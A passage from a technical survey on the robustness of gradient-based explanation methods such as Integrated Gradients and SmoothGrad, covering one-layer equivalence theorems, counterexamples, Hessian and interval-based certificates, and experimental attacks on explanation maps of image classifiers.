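where the maximum is over all x′ that differ from x by at most ε in each feature, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The size function condenses the scores into a single number, and the choice of function matters a great deal.

Suppose we measure size by the plain sum of the scores and set λ = 1. By completeness, the objective becomes the largest loss anywhere in the neighbourhood of x. Minimising this worst-case loss is adversarial training as Madry and colleagues proposed it in 2017, a standard way of making predictions robust. This equivalence holds at any depth, but Chen and colleagues note that the sum controls the attributions only weakly, because large positive and negative scores can cancel. The 1-norm ‖IG‖₁, the sum of the absolute values, is stricter because it allows no cancellation.

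For a one-layer network the two choices lead to the same objective. The theorem assumes that the loss has the form g(−y(w·x)), where the label y is 1 or −1 and g is a non-negative function with three properties:

- It is differentiable.
- It is non-decreasing, so a worse score never lowers the loss.
- It is convex, so its slope never falls as the score gets worse.

With λ = 1, the following then holds for every training example:

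ℓ(x) + max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ = max ℓ(x′) = g(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁)

The left expression is the objective for robust attributions, the middle one is adversarial training, and the right one is soft-margin training. Soft-margin training is an older method that requires examples to be on the correct side of the decision boundary and some distance from it. Here it subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from each example's margin y(w·x), which is the most that the allowed perturbations can change the weighted sum.

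For the proof, write z for −y(w·x), δᵢ for the contribution of feature i to the change in z, and δ for the sum of these contributions. Then

IGᵢ = δᵢ · (g(z + δ) − g(z)) / δ

The quotient is the average slope of g between z and z + δ, and all features share it. Because g is non-decreasing, the quotient is never negative, and because g is convex, it grows with δ. To make ‖IG‖₁ as large as possible, an attacker wants large contributions δᵢ and a steep average slope. Moving every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss achieves both. All the scores then have the same sign, so their absolute values add up to exactly the rise in the loss.

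With w = (3, 4), w·x = 0.5 and y = 1 as before, let ε = 0.1 and use the logistic loss g(z) = ln(1 + e^z). The worst perturbation lowers w·x by 0.7, and the loss rises from 0.474 to 0.798. IG divides the increase of 0.324 between the features in the ratio 3 to 4, giving 0.139 and 0.185. The largest possible total attribution equals the largest possible rise in the loss.

Logistic regression and a smooth version of the hinge loss both satisfy the conditions. The convexity condition matters because without it, attributions can cancel even in a one-layer network. An example is the bounded loss g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) with w = (1, 1), w·x = 0 and ε = 1. Raising one feature by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the loss at 0.5, but the IG scores are 0.25 and −0.25, so their absolute values sum to 0.5. This is more than the loss can rise anywhere in the neighbourhood, which is only 0.38.

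The theorem equates training objectives and does not bound how far a particular map can move. The scores IG(x, x′) also need not equal the difference between the maps a user would see for x and x′, because those maps use straight paths from a fixed baseline. Further theorems in the paper relate versions of the training objective to each other and do not require a one-layer network, but the equivalence with robust prediction under the 1-norm is specific to one-layer networks.

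### A loss that cannot rise

One hidden layer with two ReLUs is enough to break the equivalence. Consider the loss

ℓ(x₁, x₂) = c − |x₁ − x₂| = c − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

where c is large enough to keep the loss positive near the origin. At the origin the loss equals c, its highest possible value. No perturbation can raise it, so adversarial training treats this example exactly as ordinary training would. The attributions are a different matter, as the following values for c = 1 and ε = 0.1 show:

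| Perturbed input | Loss | IG scores from the origin | Sum of scores | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.80 | (−0.10, −0.10) | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0.1, 0.09) | 0.99 | (−0.10, 0.09) | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| (0.09, 0.1) | 0.99 | (0.09, −0.10) | −0.01 | 0.19 |

The total size reaches 2ε, or 0.2, the maximum for this loss. The inputs (0.1, 0.09) and (0.09, 0.1) are almost identical and have the same loss, but the scores for x₁ and x₂ both change sign between them. At one input, x₁ lowers the loss and x₂ raises it, and at the other, the reverse is true. The two scores nearly cancel at each input, so their sum does not show this change.

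When the loss can only fall near an input x, small changes to x can only make the network more confident in the correct label, so the prediction is stable. The explanation may still be unstable, and adversarial training does not penalise that instability. This cannot happen in a one-layer network with a convex, non-decreasing loss. Such a loss is convex in x, so if it cannot rise in any direction from x, it must be constant nearby, and all the attributions are zero.

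Half of the equivalence does survive at any depth. A sum of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the sum, so

‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ ≥ |ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)|

For λ = 1, the objective for robust attributions is therefore never smaller than the worst-case loss. In the counterexample, the objective is c + 2ε and the worst-case loss is c. A network that keeps the objective low also has robust predictions, but robust predictions do not guarantee small attributions. On the deeper networks that Chen and colleagues tested, training with the 1-norm generally produced more stable attributions than adversarial training.

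Later papers on training connect the two goals without restoring the equivalence. In its appendix, *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) uses completeness to relate its training method to adversarial training, and concludes that attributional robustness can be seen as an extension of the robust-prediction objective. This conclusion is compatible with the inequality and does not require equality. In *FAR* (2020), Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues propose a more general objective, which minimises the largest dissimilarity between attribution maps in a neighbourhood of the input, and show that existing training methods are more constrained versions of it. Their framework broadens what one can train for but does not prove that robust predictions are enough for robust attributions.

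### Why one-layer rankings never change

In both counterexamples, the relative importance of features changes. This cannot happen in the plain gradient of a one-layer network, as follows from a calculation that Ghorbani and colleagues use for another purpose.

They consider the score S = g(w·x), which they describe as the simplest model susceptible to attacks on its explanation. Its gradient is g′(w·x) · w, and a small perturbation δ changes this gradient by approximately g″(w·x) · (w·δ) · w. Dividing the change by the gradient gives the relative change in the score of feature i:

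(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

Ghorbani and colleagues use this formula to explain why high-dimensional inputs are more fragile. An attacker who moves each feature by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight changes w·x by w·δ = ε‖w‖₁. If w has length 1 and its components are equal in magnitude, ‖w‖₁ is the square root of the number of features, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and 388 for an image with 150,528 values. Moving each feature by ε in a random direction would typically change w·x by about ε.

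But the weight wᵢ cancels out of the formula, so the relative change is the same for every feature. If one score falls by 30%, they all do, and the ranking stays the same, with a top-k overlap of 100% and a rank correlation of 1. This also holds for large perturbations, because the gradient is always a multiple of w. In the example with w = (3, 4) and a softplus of sharpness 2, the gradient is (2.2, 2.9) where w·x = 0.5 and (0.8, 1.1) where w·x = −0.5. The second feature is a third more important than the first at both points. The one exception is a ReLU that switches off, because every score is then zero and there is no ranking.

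This consequence weakens the argument about dimension, because in the calculation the number of features increases only the change in the overall scale of the scores. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its total in their experiments to remove the scale, so the one-layer model would be perfectly robust by their measure. The argument becomes relevant again with a hidden layer, where the formula applies to each hidden unit's contribution separately. If a perturbation strengthens some contributions and weakens others, the mixture of weight vectors changes, and the ranking can change with it.

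The other explanations have the same structure in a one-layer network φ(w·x):

| Explanation | Part specific to feature i | Factor shared by all features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | wᵢ | slope of φ at w·x |
| Gradient times input | wᵢxᵢ | slope of φ at w·x |
| Integrated Gradients | wᵢ(xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) | average slope along the path |
| SmoothGrad | wᵢ | average slope over the noise |

If the shared factor is not zero, each explanation ranks the features exactly as it would for the linear model w·x. With gradient times input and IG, a perturbation can still reorder features with nearly equal scores, but only by changing the feature values, which would also reorder them in a linear model.

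The definition of a one-layer network matters here. A classifier with three or more classes that applies softmax directly to its weighted sums has no hidden layer, but it has a separate weight vector for each class. The gradient of a class probability mixes these vectors in proportions that depend on the input, so the ranking can change. The class score before softmax is linear in the input, so its gradient is constant and the ranking is fixed.

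The attack that keeps the output constant is likewise impossible in one layer. If φ is strictly increasing, as softplus is, the output determines w·x, and w·x determines the gradient, so two inputs with the same output have the same gradient map. The surfaces of constant output are flat, so they have no curvature for smoothing to reduce. The smoothing theorem covers only the one-layer case, where smoothing affects the length of the gradient but never its direction. Dombrowski and colleagues nevertheless take the theorem to suggest that SmoothGrad can smooth the curvature of a network.

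This also explains why, in a one-layer network, attacks on the prediction and on the explanation have the same direction. The Hessian is g″(w·x) · wwᵀ, so the gradient, like the output, changes only if w·x changes. If an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the strongest perturbation in both cases follows the signs of w.

Ghorbani and colleagues calculated that the two directions can differ in a network with a hidden layer. Two hidden units are enough to show this. The network softplus₁₀(x₁) + softplus₁₀(x₂) has the same output at (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), but its gradient is (0.73, 0.27) at the first point and (0.27, 0.73) at the second, so the ranking of the two features reverses. At both points, a small step of a given length changes the gradient by about the same amount in every direction, including the direction in which the output does not change to first order.

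### Can the theorems extend to more layers?

Other theoretical work on softplus has run into the same limit for a different reason. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) studies Integrated Hessians, a method that scores pairs of features by integrating second derivatives along a path. It bounds the number of points k needed to approximate the integral to within an error η for a network with d input features:

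k ≤ O(dβ²/η)

A smaller β therefore reduces the computation needed for the explanation, but this theorem also covers only a one-layer softplus network. Its proof relies on the network's output being monotonic along the path, so that sums using the left and right ends of each interval bound the error. The output of a network with a hidden layer can both rise and fall along the path, in which case the proof no longer applies.

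*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a later paper from Dombrowski's group, proves a bound on the Hessian of networks with many layers, but its main text does not extend the equality between SmoothGrad and β-smoothing to such networks. No proof of either equality has been found for networks with several nonlinear layers. One may exist for special classes of networks, but a general proof is impossible because the stacked ReLUs and the loss c − |x₁ − x₂| are counterexamples.

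An approximate theorem is still conceivable. For smoothing, it would have to bound the gap between the two maps in terms of the weights and the depth. In the stack of ReLUs, this gap can grow with every layer even when all the weights equal 1. For training, the theorem would have to bound how much attribution can cancel when the worst-case loss is low. That seems to require an additional condition on the network, because with the loss c − |x₁ − x₂|, the worst-case loss does not rise while the attributions reach their maximum.

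## What can be guaranteed for a network with many layers as it stands?

The 2019 equalities fail when a network has a second nonlinearity, but a robustness guarantee needs only an upper limit on how much the gradient can change. Such limits exist for networks of any depth, and several apply to the network's plain gradient, without averaging over noisy inputs. For networks of practical size, these limits are usually far too loose to be useful.

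### The Hessian bound

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* proves a limit of this kind for fully connected networks with L layers and a smooth activation σ after each of them. Let W₁ to W_L be the weight matrices, and let ‖W‖ be the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the slope of σ never exceeds a in absolute value and its second derivative never exceeds b, then at every input

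‖H‖ ≤ b · Σ a^(L+m−2) · (‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_m‖)² · ‖W_{m+1}‖ · … · ‖W_L‖

where the sum runs over m = 1, …, L. For softplus, a = 1 and b = β/4, so the bound for two layers is

‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) · (‖W₁‖² · ‖W₂‖ + ‖W₁‖² · ‖W₂‖²)

The products come from applying the chain rule twice. The gradient is a product of every weight matrix and the slopes of the units. The weights are constant, so the gradient can change only if some of the slopes change. The slope of a unit in layer m changes at a rate of σ″ times the gradient of the weighted sum entering that unit, and this second gradient contains W₁ to W_m again. These matrices appear twice and the later ones once. The sum runs over m because the changing slope can be in any layer. The exponent of a is the number of remaining slopes, L − 1 from the first product and m − 1 from the second.

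In a single formula, with z_p for the weighted sum entering unit p and u_p for the derivative of the output with respect to that unit's activation,

H = Σ u_p · σ″(z_p) · ∇z_p ∇z_pᵀ

where the sum runs over all units in all layers. For one hidden layer with a linear output, this is the formula that Ghorbani and colleagues used.

The step from the Hessian to the explanation is short. If ‖H‖ is at most H* everywhere, then adding up the changes along the straight line from x to x + δ gives

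‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ H* · ‖δ‖

This bound is more convenient than the 2019 curvature theorem because the two inputs need not have the same output, the distance is the ordinary one that an attacker's budget limits, and the gradient may be arbitrarily small between the inputs. However, it applies to the raw gradient, including its overall scale. Doubling the bound and dividing it by ‖∇f(x)‖, which is known once the map has been computed, gives a bound for the normalised gradient. For IG, a point a fraction α of the way along the path moves by only αδ, so the average gradient on the path changes by at most half of H* · ‖δ‖.

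### How large the bound is

Suppose every weight matrix has norm 4 and β = 1. The table compares the Hessian bound with a much simpler limit on the change in the gradient:

| Layers | Hessian bound | Simple limit on any change | Step at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1,344 | 64 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 349,184 | 1,024 | 0.003 |

A simple limit on how much the gradient can change, however far the input moves, is the product of the weight norms, ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_L‖. Each component of the gradient is a sum over all routes from an input feature to the output, and each route contributes the product of its weights times some slopes between 0 and 1. Moving the input changes only the slopes, so it can change a route's contribution by at most the absolute value of its weight product. Summed over all routes, these changes are at most the product of the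 norms.

For five layers, the Hessian bound improves on this limit only for steps shorter than 0.003. The smallest noise in the paper's experiments, on CIFAR-10 images, has a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixel range. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that noise has a length of about 0.28, nearly a hundred times that threshold.

If all norms equal w, the bound is (β/4) · (w^(L+1) + … + w^(2L)). The last term dominates when w is well above 1, so each additional layer multiplies the bound by about w², or 16 in the example. With w = 1 and β = 1, the bound for five layers is only 1.25, so depth alone does not make it large. Explaining a class score before softmax helps a little, because no activation follows the last layer. The largest term then disappears, and the five-layer bound in the example falls from 349,184 to 87,040.

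As with the curvature theorem, a smaller β tightens the bound, but one cannot tighten it merely by rewriting the same function with a smaller β. An appendix to the paper shows that multiplying the first layer's weights and all hidden biases by 10 and dividing the last layer's weights by 10 turns a softplus network with β = 10 into one with β = 1 that computes the same function. The Hessian bound for a class score stays the same because the first layer's norm enters squared and the last layer's only once, so their combined change cancels the reduction in β.

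Much of the bound's looseness comes from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. A softplus unit reaches its largest second derivative at zero, where its slope is only ½, but the bound uses the largest second derivative in one term and a slope of 1 for the same unit in another. It also assumes that each layer passes its signal in exactly the direction the next layer amplifies most, and that no contributions cancel.

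For the networks trained for the paper, the formula gives values far above the estimated Hessian norms. These networks have six layers of weights, four convolutional and two fully connected. One of them, with β = 10 and an average weight norm of 30, has an estimated Hessian norm of 504, but inserting 30 for each layer into the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁶. Even for a strongly regularised network with β = 0.5 and an average norm of 3.35, the estimate is 0.97 and the formula gives about 100,000. This network classifies only 72% of the test images correctly.

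These comparisons are rough. They use an average norm in place of six separate ones, and the networks contain pooling layers, which the theorem does not cover. A convolution written as a full matrix repeats its filter at every position, so it has a larger norm than the filter. The Hessian figures are averages estimated with random vectors, so the largest value at any input could be much higher, though it is unlikely to be higher by fourteen orders of magnitude.

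### Tighter norms and local bounds

The Frobenius norm makes the bound larger than necessary because it adds up a matrix's stretching in all directions. A bound on a single step needs only the operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A 16 by 16 rotation matrix has a Frobenius norm of 4 but does not stretch any vector, so its operator norm is 1. If the four hidden matrices in the five-layer example are rotations and the output weights form a vector of length 4, all the Frobenius norms are still 4. Using operator norms in the same formula reduces the bound from 349,184 to 8.

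This is the best case, but it explains why later work uses operator norms. Singla and Feizi first bounded the Hessian of a network's class scores in this line of research in 2020, according to Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give a rule for building up the bound layer by layer. Write Lip(f) for the Lipschitz constant of a function and Curv(f) for the Lipschitz constant of its derivative. If g is the part of the network already processed and f is the next layer, then

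Curv(f∘g) ≤ Lip(f) · Curv(g) + Curv(f) · Lip(g)²

The square arises for the same reason as the squared norms in the Hessian bound. Entesari and colleagues estimate Lip(g) using the norms of products of consecutive weight matrices as well as the norms of individual matrices, which accounts for some of the cancellation between layers. Their rule requires the activation to have a continuous first derivative but does not require a second derivative to exist, so it covers most smooth activations but not ReLU.

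They also introduce an anchored constant, which fixes one of the two inputs in the Lipschitz condition. The activation tanh has an ordinary Lipschitz constant of 1, but its constant anchored at the input 2 is below 0.582. Anchoring suits explanations because a user wants to know how far the map for one particular image could move, not how far apart the maps of two arbitrary images could be. In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the anchored bounds were clearly tighter than the global ones.

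Entesari and colleagues use these constants to certify predictions, not explanations. The gradient at x gives a first estimate of how quickly a perturbation could shrink the correct class's lead, and the curvature bound limits the error of this estimate. Their largest network has six layers and 4 million parameters, and they trained it on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the curvature bound. It classified 62.1% of the test images correctly, and for 52.1% they could prove that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 36/255, or 0.14, would change the correct label. With standard training, the same architecture was almost as accurate, but the certified share was zero. The curvature bound also limits how much the gradient can change, but they do not report how much of an explanation this would protect.

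A different way to reduce the bound is to consider only a small region around the input. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, compute two matrices N and M such that

uᵀNu ≤ uᵀHu ≤ uᵀMu

for every direction u and every input in the region. The Hessian can then stretch a step by no more than the larger of the two operator norms. Unlike a single number for the whole input space, the two matrices can reflect that the network is nearly flat near this image or curved in only a few directions.

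Entesari and Fazlyab go one derivative further and bound how fast the Hessian changes. If K is a Lipschitz constant for the Hessian, it follows that

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ ‖H(x)‖ · ‖δ‖ + ½ · K · ‖δ‖²

The first term uses the Hessian at x, which can be computed, so the worst-case constant K affects only the second term. For a single softplus unit with β = 1 at z = 3, the second derivative is 0.045, compared with a maximum of 0.25, and K is 0.096. Moving z by 0.1 then changes the slope by at most 0.0050, whereas the global bound allows 0.025. The actual change for a step towards zero is 0.0047.

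The second term dominates for large steps, and K grows even faster with depth than the Hessian bound because the formula for K contains cubes of Lipschitz constants. Entesari and Fazlyab apply K to a network's output, not its gradient. They tested it on a simulated quadrotor's controller, a network with six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 tanh units and three outputs, or about 1,400 parameters.

### What the ReLU version bounds

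All these results need a smooth activation, and the Hessian bound gives no finite limit for ReLU. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* therefore includes a separate theorem for ReLU networks, which counts kinks instead of measuring curvature. No single jump of the gradient at a kink can be larger than the product of all the weight norms, P = ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_L‖. If a path from x to x′ keeps the output constant and crosses N kinks, the theorem gives

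‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖² ≤ N · P²

This bound does not depend on the length of the step, so it is not a Lipschitz bound. In the earlier example 3 · ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the hidden weights have norm 2 and the output weights have norm 3.7, so P is 7.5. The two inputs on either side of the kink are 0.003 apart, and their gradients differ by 2.8, which is within the bound. The bound would still be 7.5 if the inputs were a millionth apart.

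The theorem also never improves on a simpler limit on the change once a path crosses a kink. That limit comes from the argument about routes through the network, which applies to ReLU too because its slopes are always 0 or 1. The limit is P for any two inputs, without counting kinks or requiring a constant output. The theorem's proof adds up the squares of the jumps, which is not valid in general because jumps in similar directions reinforce one another. The inequality is still true, because the change never exceeds P.

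The paper concludes that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, certifiably improves robustness for ReLU networks too. This holds for the absolute change in the gradient, but it need not hold for the map that a user sees. Dividing the last layer's weights by ten divides both P and every gradient by ten, so the relative importance of the features stays the same at every input and is just as unstable as before.

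A useful guarantee for a ReLU network has to rule out kinks throughout a neighbourhood of the input. If no unit can switch on or off within a given radius, the network is linear there and its gradient is constant.

### Intervals through both passes

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, check for this with interval arithmetic. Their method starts from a box that contains every allowed input, with each feature between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, and then proceeds in two passes:

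1. The forward pass computes, layer by layer, a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit.
2. These values determine the possible slopes. A ReLU whose input is certainly positive has slope 1, one whose input is certainly negative has slope 0, and any other has a slope somewhere in the interval from 0 to 1.
3. The backward pass multiplies the slopes and weights from the output back to the input, again with intervals, and gives a lowest and a highest possible value for each component of the gradient.

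The true gradient lies within these limits for every input in the box. The whole calculation takes about as much computing as four ordinary forward passes.

A network with two hidden units in the first layer and one unit in the second is enough to follow the calculation by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − 0.5)

Near the input (1, 1), the two inner units are on, so the function is just x₂ − 0.5 and its gradient is (0, 1). The intervals for two values of ε are as follows:

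| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| ReLU(x₁) | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Input to the last unit | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| Slope of the last unit | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Derivative with respect to x₁ | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Derivative with respect to x₂ | 1 | 0 to 1 |

With ε = 0.1, the last unit is certainly on. The backward pass sends 1 to the first hidden unit and −1 to the second. Both units pass their values to x₁, where they cancel, and only the first passes its value to x₂. This gives the exact gradient and proves that it is the same everywhere in the box.

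With ε = 0.2, the proof fails although the gradient is still constant. The input to the last unit simplifies to x₂ − 0.5, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Interval arithmetic lets the two hidden units vary independently, although both contain x₁, and so gives a lower limit of −0.1. The same problem occurs in the backward pass. The two contributions to the gradient with respect to x₁ are the slope of the last unit and its negative, which always cancel, but as separate intervals they add up to a range from −1 to 1. In this example, the method can certify a constant gradient only up to ε = 0.17, although the gradient is constant up to ε = 0.5, and such errors accumulate with every layer.

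The intervals apply to the plain gradient. Multiplying them by the possible values of each feature gives limits for gradient times input. IG would require bounding the gradient along the whole path from the baseline, which involves a much larger region than a small box around x. The intervals can also guarantee that one feature outranks another, if the smallest possible magnitude of its score exceeds the largest possible magnitude of the other's.

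### From intervals to certificates

Wicker and colleagues derive two certificates from the final intervals. To rule out a targeted attack, they take the value in each feature's interval that is closest to the attacker's target map. If even this map is too far from the target in mean squared error, no attack within the box can succeed. To rule out an untargeted attack, they take the end of each interval further from the original score and test whether the resulting map is still acceptable. Both tests are conservative because the values they combine from different features may never occur together at a single input.

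For ordinary networks, the intervals are too wide to certify anything of interest. Wicker and colleagues therefore train networks to have narrow intervals, by minimising

loss + α · (sum of the widths of all the gradient intervals)

The added term is zero only if the gradient is constant throughout the box, so training pushes the network to be linear around each training example. Strong enough training turned the network into a linear classifier on a toy problem with two inputs. Such a classifier can learn only simple distinctions, so accuracy would probably fall on harder tasks.

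They tested the method on six datasets. Adult contains census records with the task of predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and German Credit contains data on people with good or bad credit ratings. Besides MNIST, they used three collections of small medical images, which show chest X-rays, skin conditions and blood cells. The table gives the reported cost in accuracy:

| Dataset | Input | Network | Reduction in test accuracy |
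|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, German Credit | personal data | two hidden layers of 256 units | none |
| MNIST | 784 pixels | fully connected or convolutional | 2% for each 0.01 added to ε in training |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 784 pixels | convolutional | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | 2,352 values | convolutional | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | 2,352 values | convolutional | 20% |

The convolutional network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 units. The fully connected MNIST network has two layers, each with 128 units according to the main text but 256 according to the appendix. For the medical images, Wicker and colleagues trained with ε = 0.01 and tested with ε = 0.025, which is about 6 of the 255 steps in brightness.

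In the main comparisons, only networks trained with the interval penalty achieved more than trivial certified robustness. The largest drop in accuracy, 20%, came with a rise in the certified share of images from 0% to 73%. In the text, this drop is for BloodMNIST, but a figure caption gives both numbers alongside a DermaMNIST image. In an additional experiment on MNIST, with a one-hidden-layer network and a smaller ε of 0.0125, penalising the length of the gradient also produced some certificates, though considerably fewer than the interval penalty.

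A failed certificate does not show that an explanation is fragile. On PneumoniaMNIST, the network with standard training resisted the targeted attacks well, but the method could not certify its explanations. The experiment does not show whether the attacks were too weak to find a bad input or the intervals were too wide to prove that none exists.

The certificates also exclude only certain changes to the map. For images, the targets were twenty maps that each highlight a block of five by five pixels near a corner. For the fully connected MNIST networks, Wicker and colleagues proved that no image at all, even with ε = 1, has a gradient map close to any of these targets. This is a strong result about corners, but it does not rule out the map moving from one part of a digit to another. In the untargeted test on MNIST, their threshold allowed the worst-case map to be twice as long as the original.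 A map within that limit could still rank the pixels in a completely different order.

On the financial data, a targeted attack counted as successful if it moved gender into the five most important features. A certificate against this attack guarantees that small changes to an applicant's data cannot make the model appear to rely on gender. A bank or a regulator might want that guarantee, although it does not show that the model is fair.

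Wicker and colleagues also compared their training with a method that uses intervals to certify predictions. On PneumoniaMNIST, the average width of the gradient intervals was 10.2 after standard training and 0.026 after training for certified predictions. Their own training reduced it by roughly another factor of 100. Training for certified predictions therefore also narrowed the gradient intervals, even though robust predictions and robust attributions are not equivalent for these networks.

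The same calculation can handle uncertain weights as well as uncertain inputs, unlike bounds that treat the network as fixed. Wicker and colleagues tested it with weights that could vary by 2.5% of their value. To multiply two intervals, they use a further approximation, a fast rule based on each interval's centre and width. This rule can overestimate the range even when neither interval is centred on zero, although they describe it as exact in that case. For a factor between 1 and 2 and another between 1 and 3, it gives a product between 0 and 6, whereas the true range is 1 to 6.

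### How far the methods scale

The largest networks for which Wicker and colleagues certify explanations have somewhat more than half a million parameters. They state that the method does not extend to VGG-16, the network of about 138 million parameters that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked in 2019, because the approximation errors become too large for a meaningful certificate. The method's backward pass also cannot handle pooling layers, which VGG-16 contains, or batch normalisation, a standard component of many later image classifiers. Entesari and colleagues certify a larger network, with 4 million parameters, but their certificates cover predictions rather than explanations.

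A more exact method for ReLU networks is to write the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which each unit has a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Given enough time, a solver finds the exact limits, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of units whose state is uncertain. Wicker and colleagues consider this infeasible for their convolutional networks.

Another option is to divide the box into smaller ones and bound each separately. In the example with ε = 0.2, halving the range of x₁ is enough. In both halves, the lower limit for the input to the last unit rises from −0.1 to 0.1, so the unit is certainly on and the gradient is constant in the whole box. Entesari and Fazlyab use this strategy to bound the output of their quadrotor controller. With the bound on the Hessian's rate of change, they needed about 120,000 subdivisions for a tolerance of 0.01,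 compared with 908,000 for the earlier method, which used only the gradient and a bound on the Hessian. For a tolerance of 0.001, the new bound reduced the number of subdivisions from 1.6 million to 435,000, but the running time only from 555 seconds to 531. The controller has six inputs, whereas a DermaMNIST image has 2,352, and halving the range of just 20 of them produces more than a million boxes.

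## Does smoothing the explanation make it robust?

When a network's gradient changes sharply between nearby inputs, β-smoothing and SmoothGrad can smooth the explanation without changing the network. The original network still makes every prediction, so its accuracy stays the same and it needs no retraining. In experiments, both methods usually make explanation maps harder to manipulate. SmoothGrad also has a robustness guarantee for networks of any depth, but at the usual noise levels it covers only perturbations much smaller than those used in the attacks.

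### Two ways to soften a kink

Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 works well for β-smoothing. The method takes one forward and one backward pass, like an ordinary gradient. SmoothGrad needs both passes for every noisy copy of the input, and typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

The earlier example 3 · ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₂ − x₁) shows what both methods do to a kink:

| Explanation | At (1.001, 0.999) | At (0.999, 1.001) | Length of the change |
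|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 2.83 |
| β-smoothing, β = 1 | (1.195, 1.730) | (1.192, 1.732) | 0.004 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.15, exact average | (2.008, 1.992) | (1.992, 2.008) | 0.021 |

Both methods almost remove the jump. SmoothGrad scores the two features about equally, because about half of the noisy copies fall on each side of the kink. β-smoothing ranks x₂ first at both inputs. It also softens the first two units, although neither is near its kink, and this reduces x₁'s score more than x₂'s because x₁'s unit has the larger output weight. The two settings are not equally strong, since β = 1 corresponds to noise with σ of about 1.7 for a single unit with a weight vector of length 1.

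A β-smoothed map describes a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, which may compute something different from the original. With β = 0.8, a softplus unit outputs 0.87 at zero, where a ReLU outputs 0, and these offsets feed into every later layer. For DenseNet-121, Dombrowski and colleagues had to start their attack at β = 30 instead of 10, because at lower values the softplus map no longer resembled the ReLU map. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats such a gap between a network and its smooth surrogate as a loss of faithfulness.

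### Attacks on smoothed maps

Dombrowski and colleagues first tested smoothing against an attacker who does not expect it. They manipulated images to give a false map on the ReLU network, then explained those images with smaller and smaller values of β. The map moved away from the attacker's target and back towards the original, for all six explanation methods. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad, with ten noisy copies per image, had the same effect.

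An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly. The group ran 100 such targeted attacks on the plain gradient and on layer-wise relevance propagation, using β = 0.8 for the smoothed versions. Attacks on smoothed maps mostly ended further from their target than attacks on unsmoothed maps, even though they changed the images as much or more. SmoothGrad and β-smoothing gave comparable protection.

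However, the attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for at most 500 steps for five of the six explanation methods, compared with 1,500 steps for most unsmoothed maps. A smoother objective may need fewer steps, but a longer search might also have come closer to the target. The comparison between SmoothGrad and the plain gradient is fairer because both attacks ran for 1,500 steps.

Wang and colleagues attacked several explanations of ResNet classifiers with perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps per value. Besides SmoothGrad they tested Uniform Gradient, their own variant, which draws the noise from a uniform distribution. They used 50 noisy copies and multiplied the gradients by the input. They report each result as an area under a curve over the four perturbation sizes, and dividing by the width of that range gives these averages for the attack on the highest-scored pixels:

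| Dataset and measure | Plain gradient | IG | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rank correlation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, cosine distance | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, rank correlation | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, cosine distance | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Cosine distance is 0 for maps that point in the same direction and 1 for perpendicular ones. Averaging over noise clearly helped on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it made little difference, and SmoothGrad preserved the ranking of the features less well than the plain gradient did. The number of pixels may not explain this difference between the datasets, because the networks also differed and the noise was 20% of the pixel range on ImageNet but 10% on CIFAR-10. The attacks also ran for only 50 steps each.

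In a separate test on 200 ImageNet images, Wang and colleagues computed perturbations to attack only the plain gradient. These perturbations also changed the IG maps considerably, but changed the SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient maps less.

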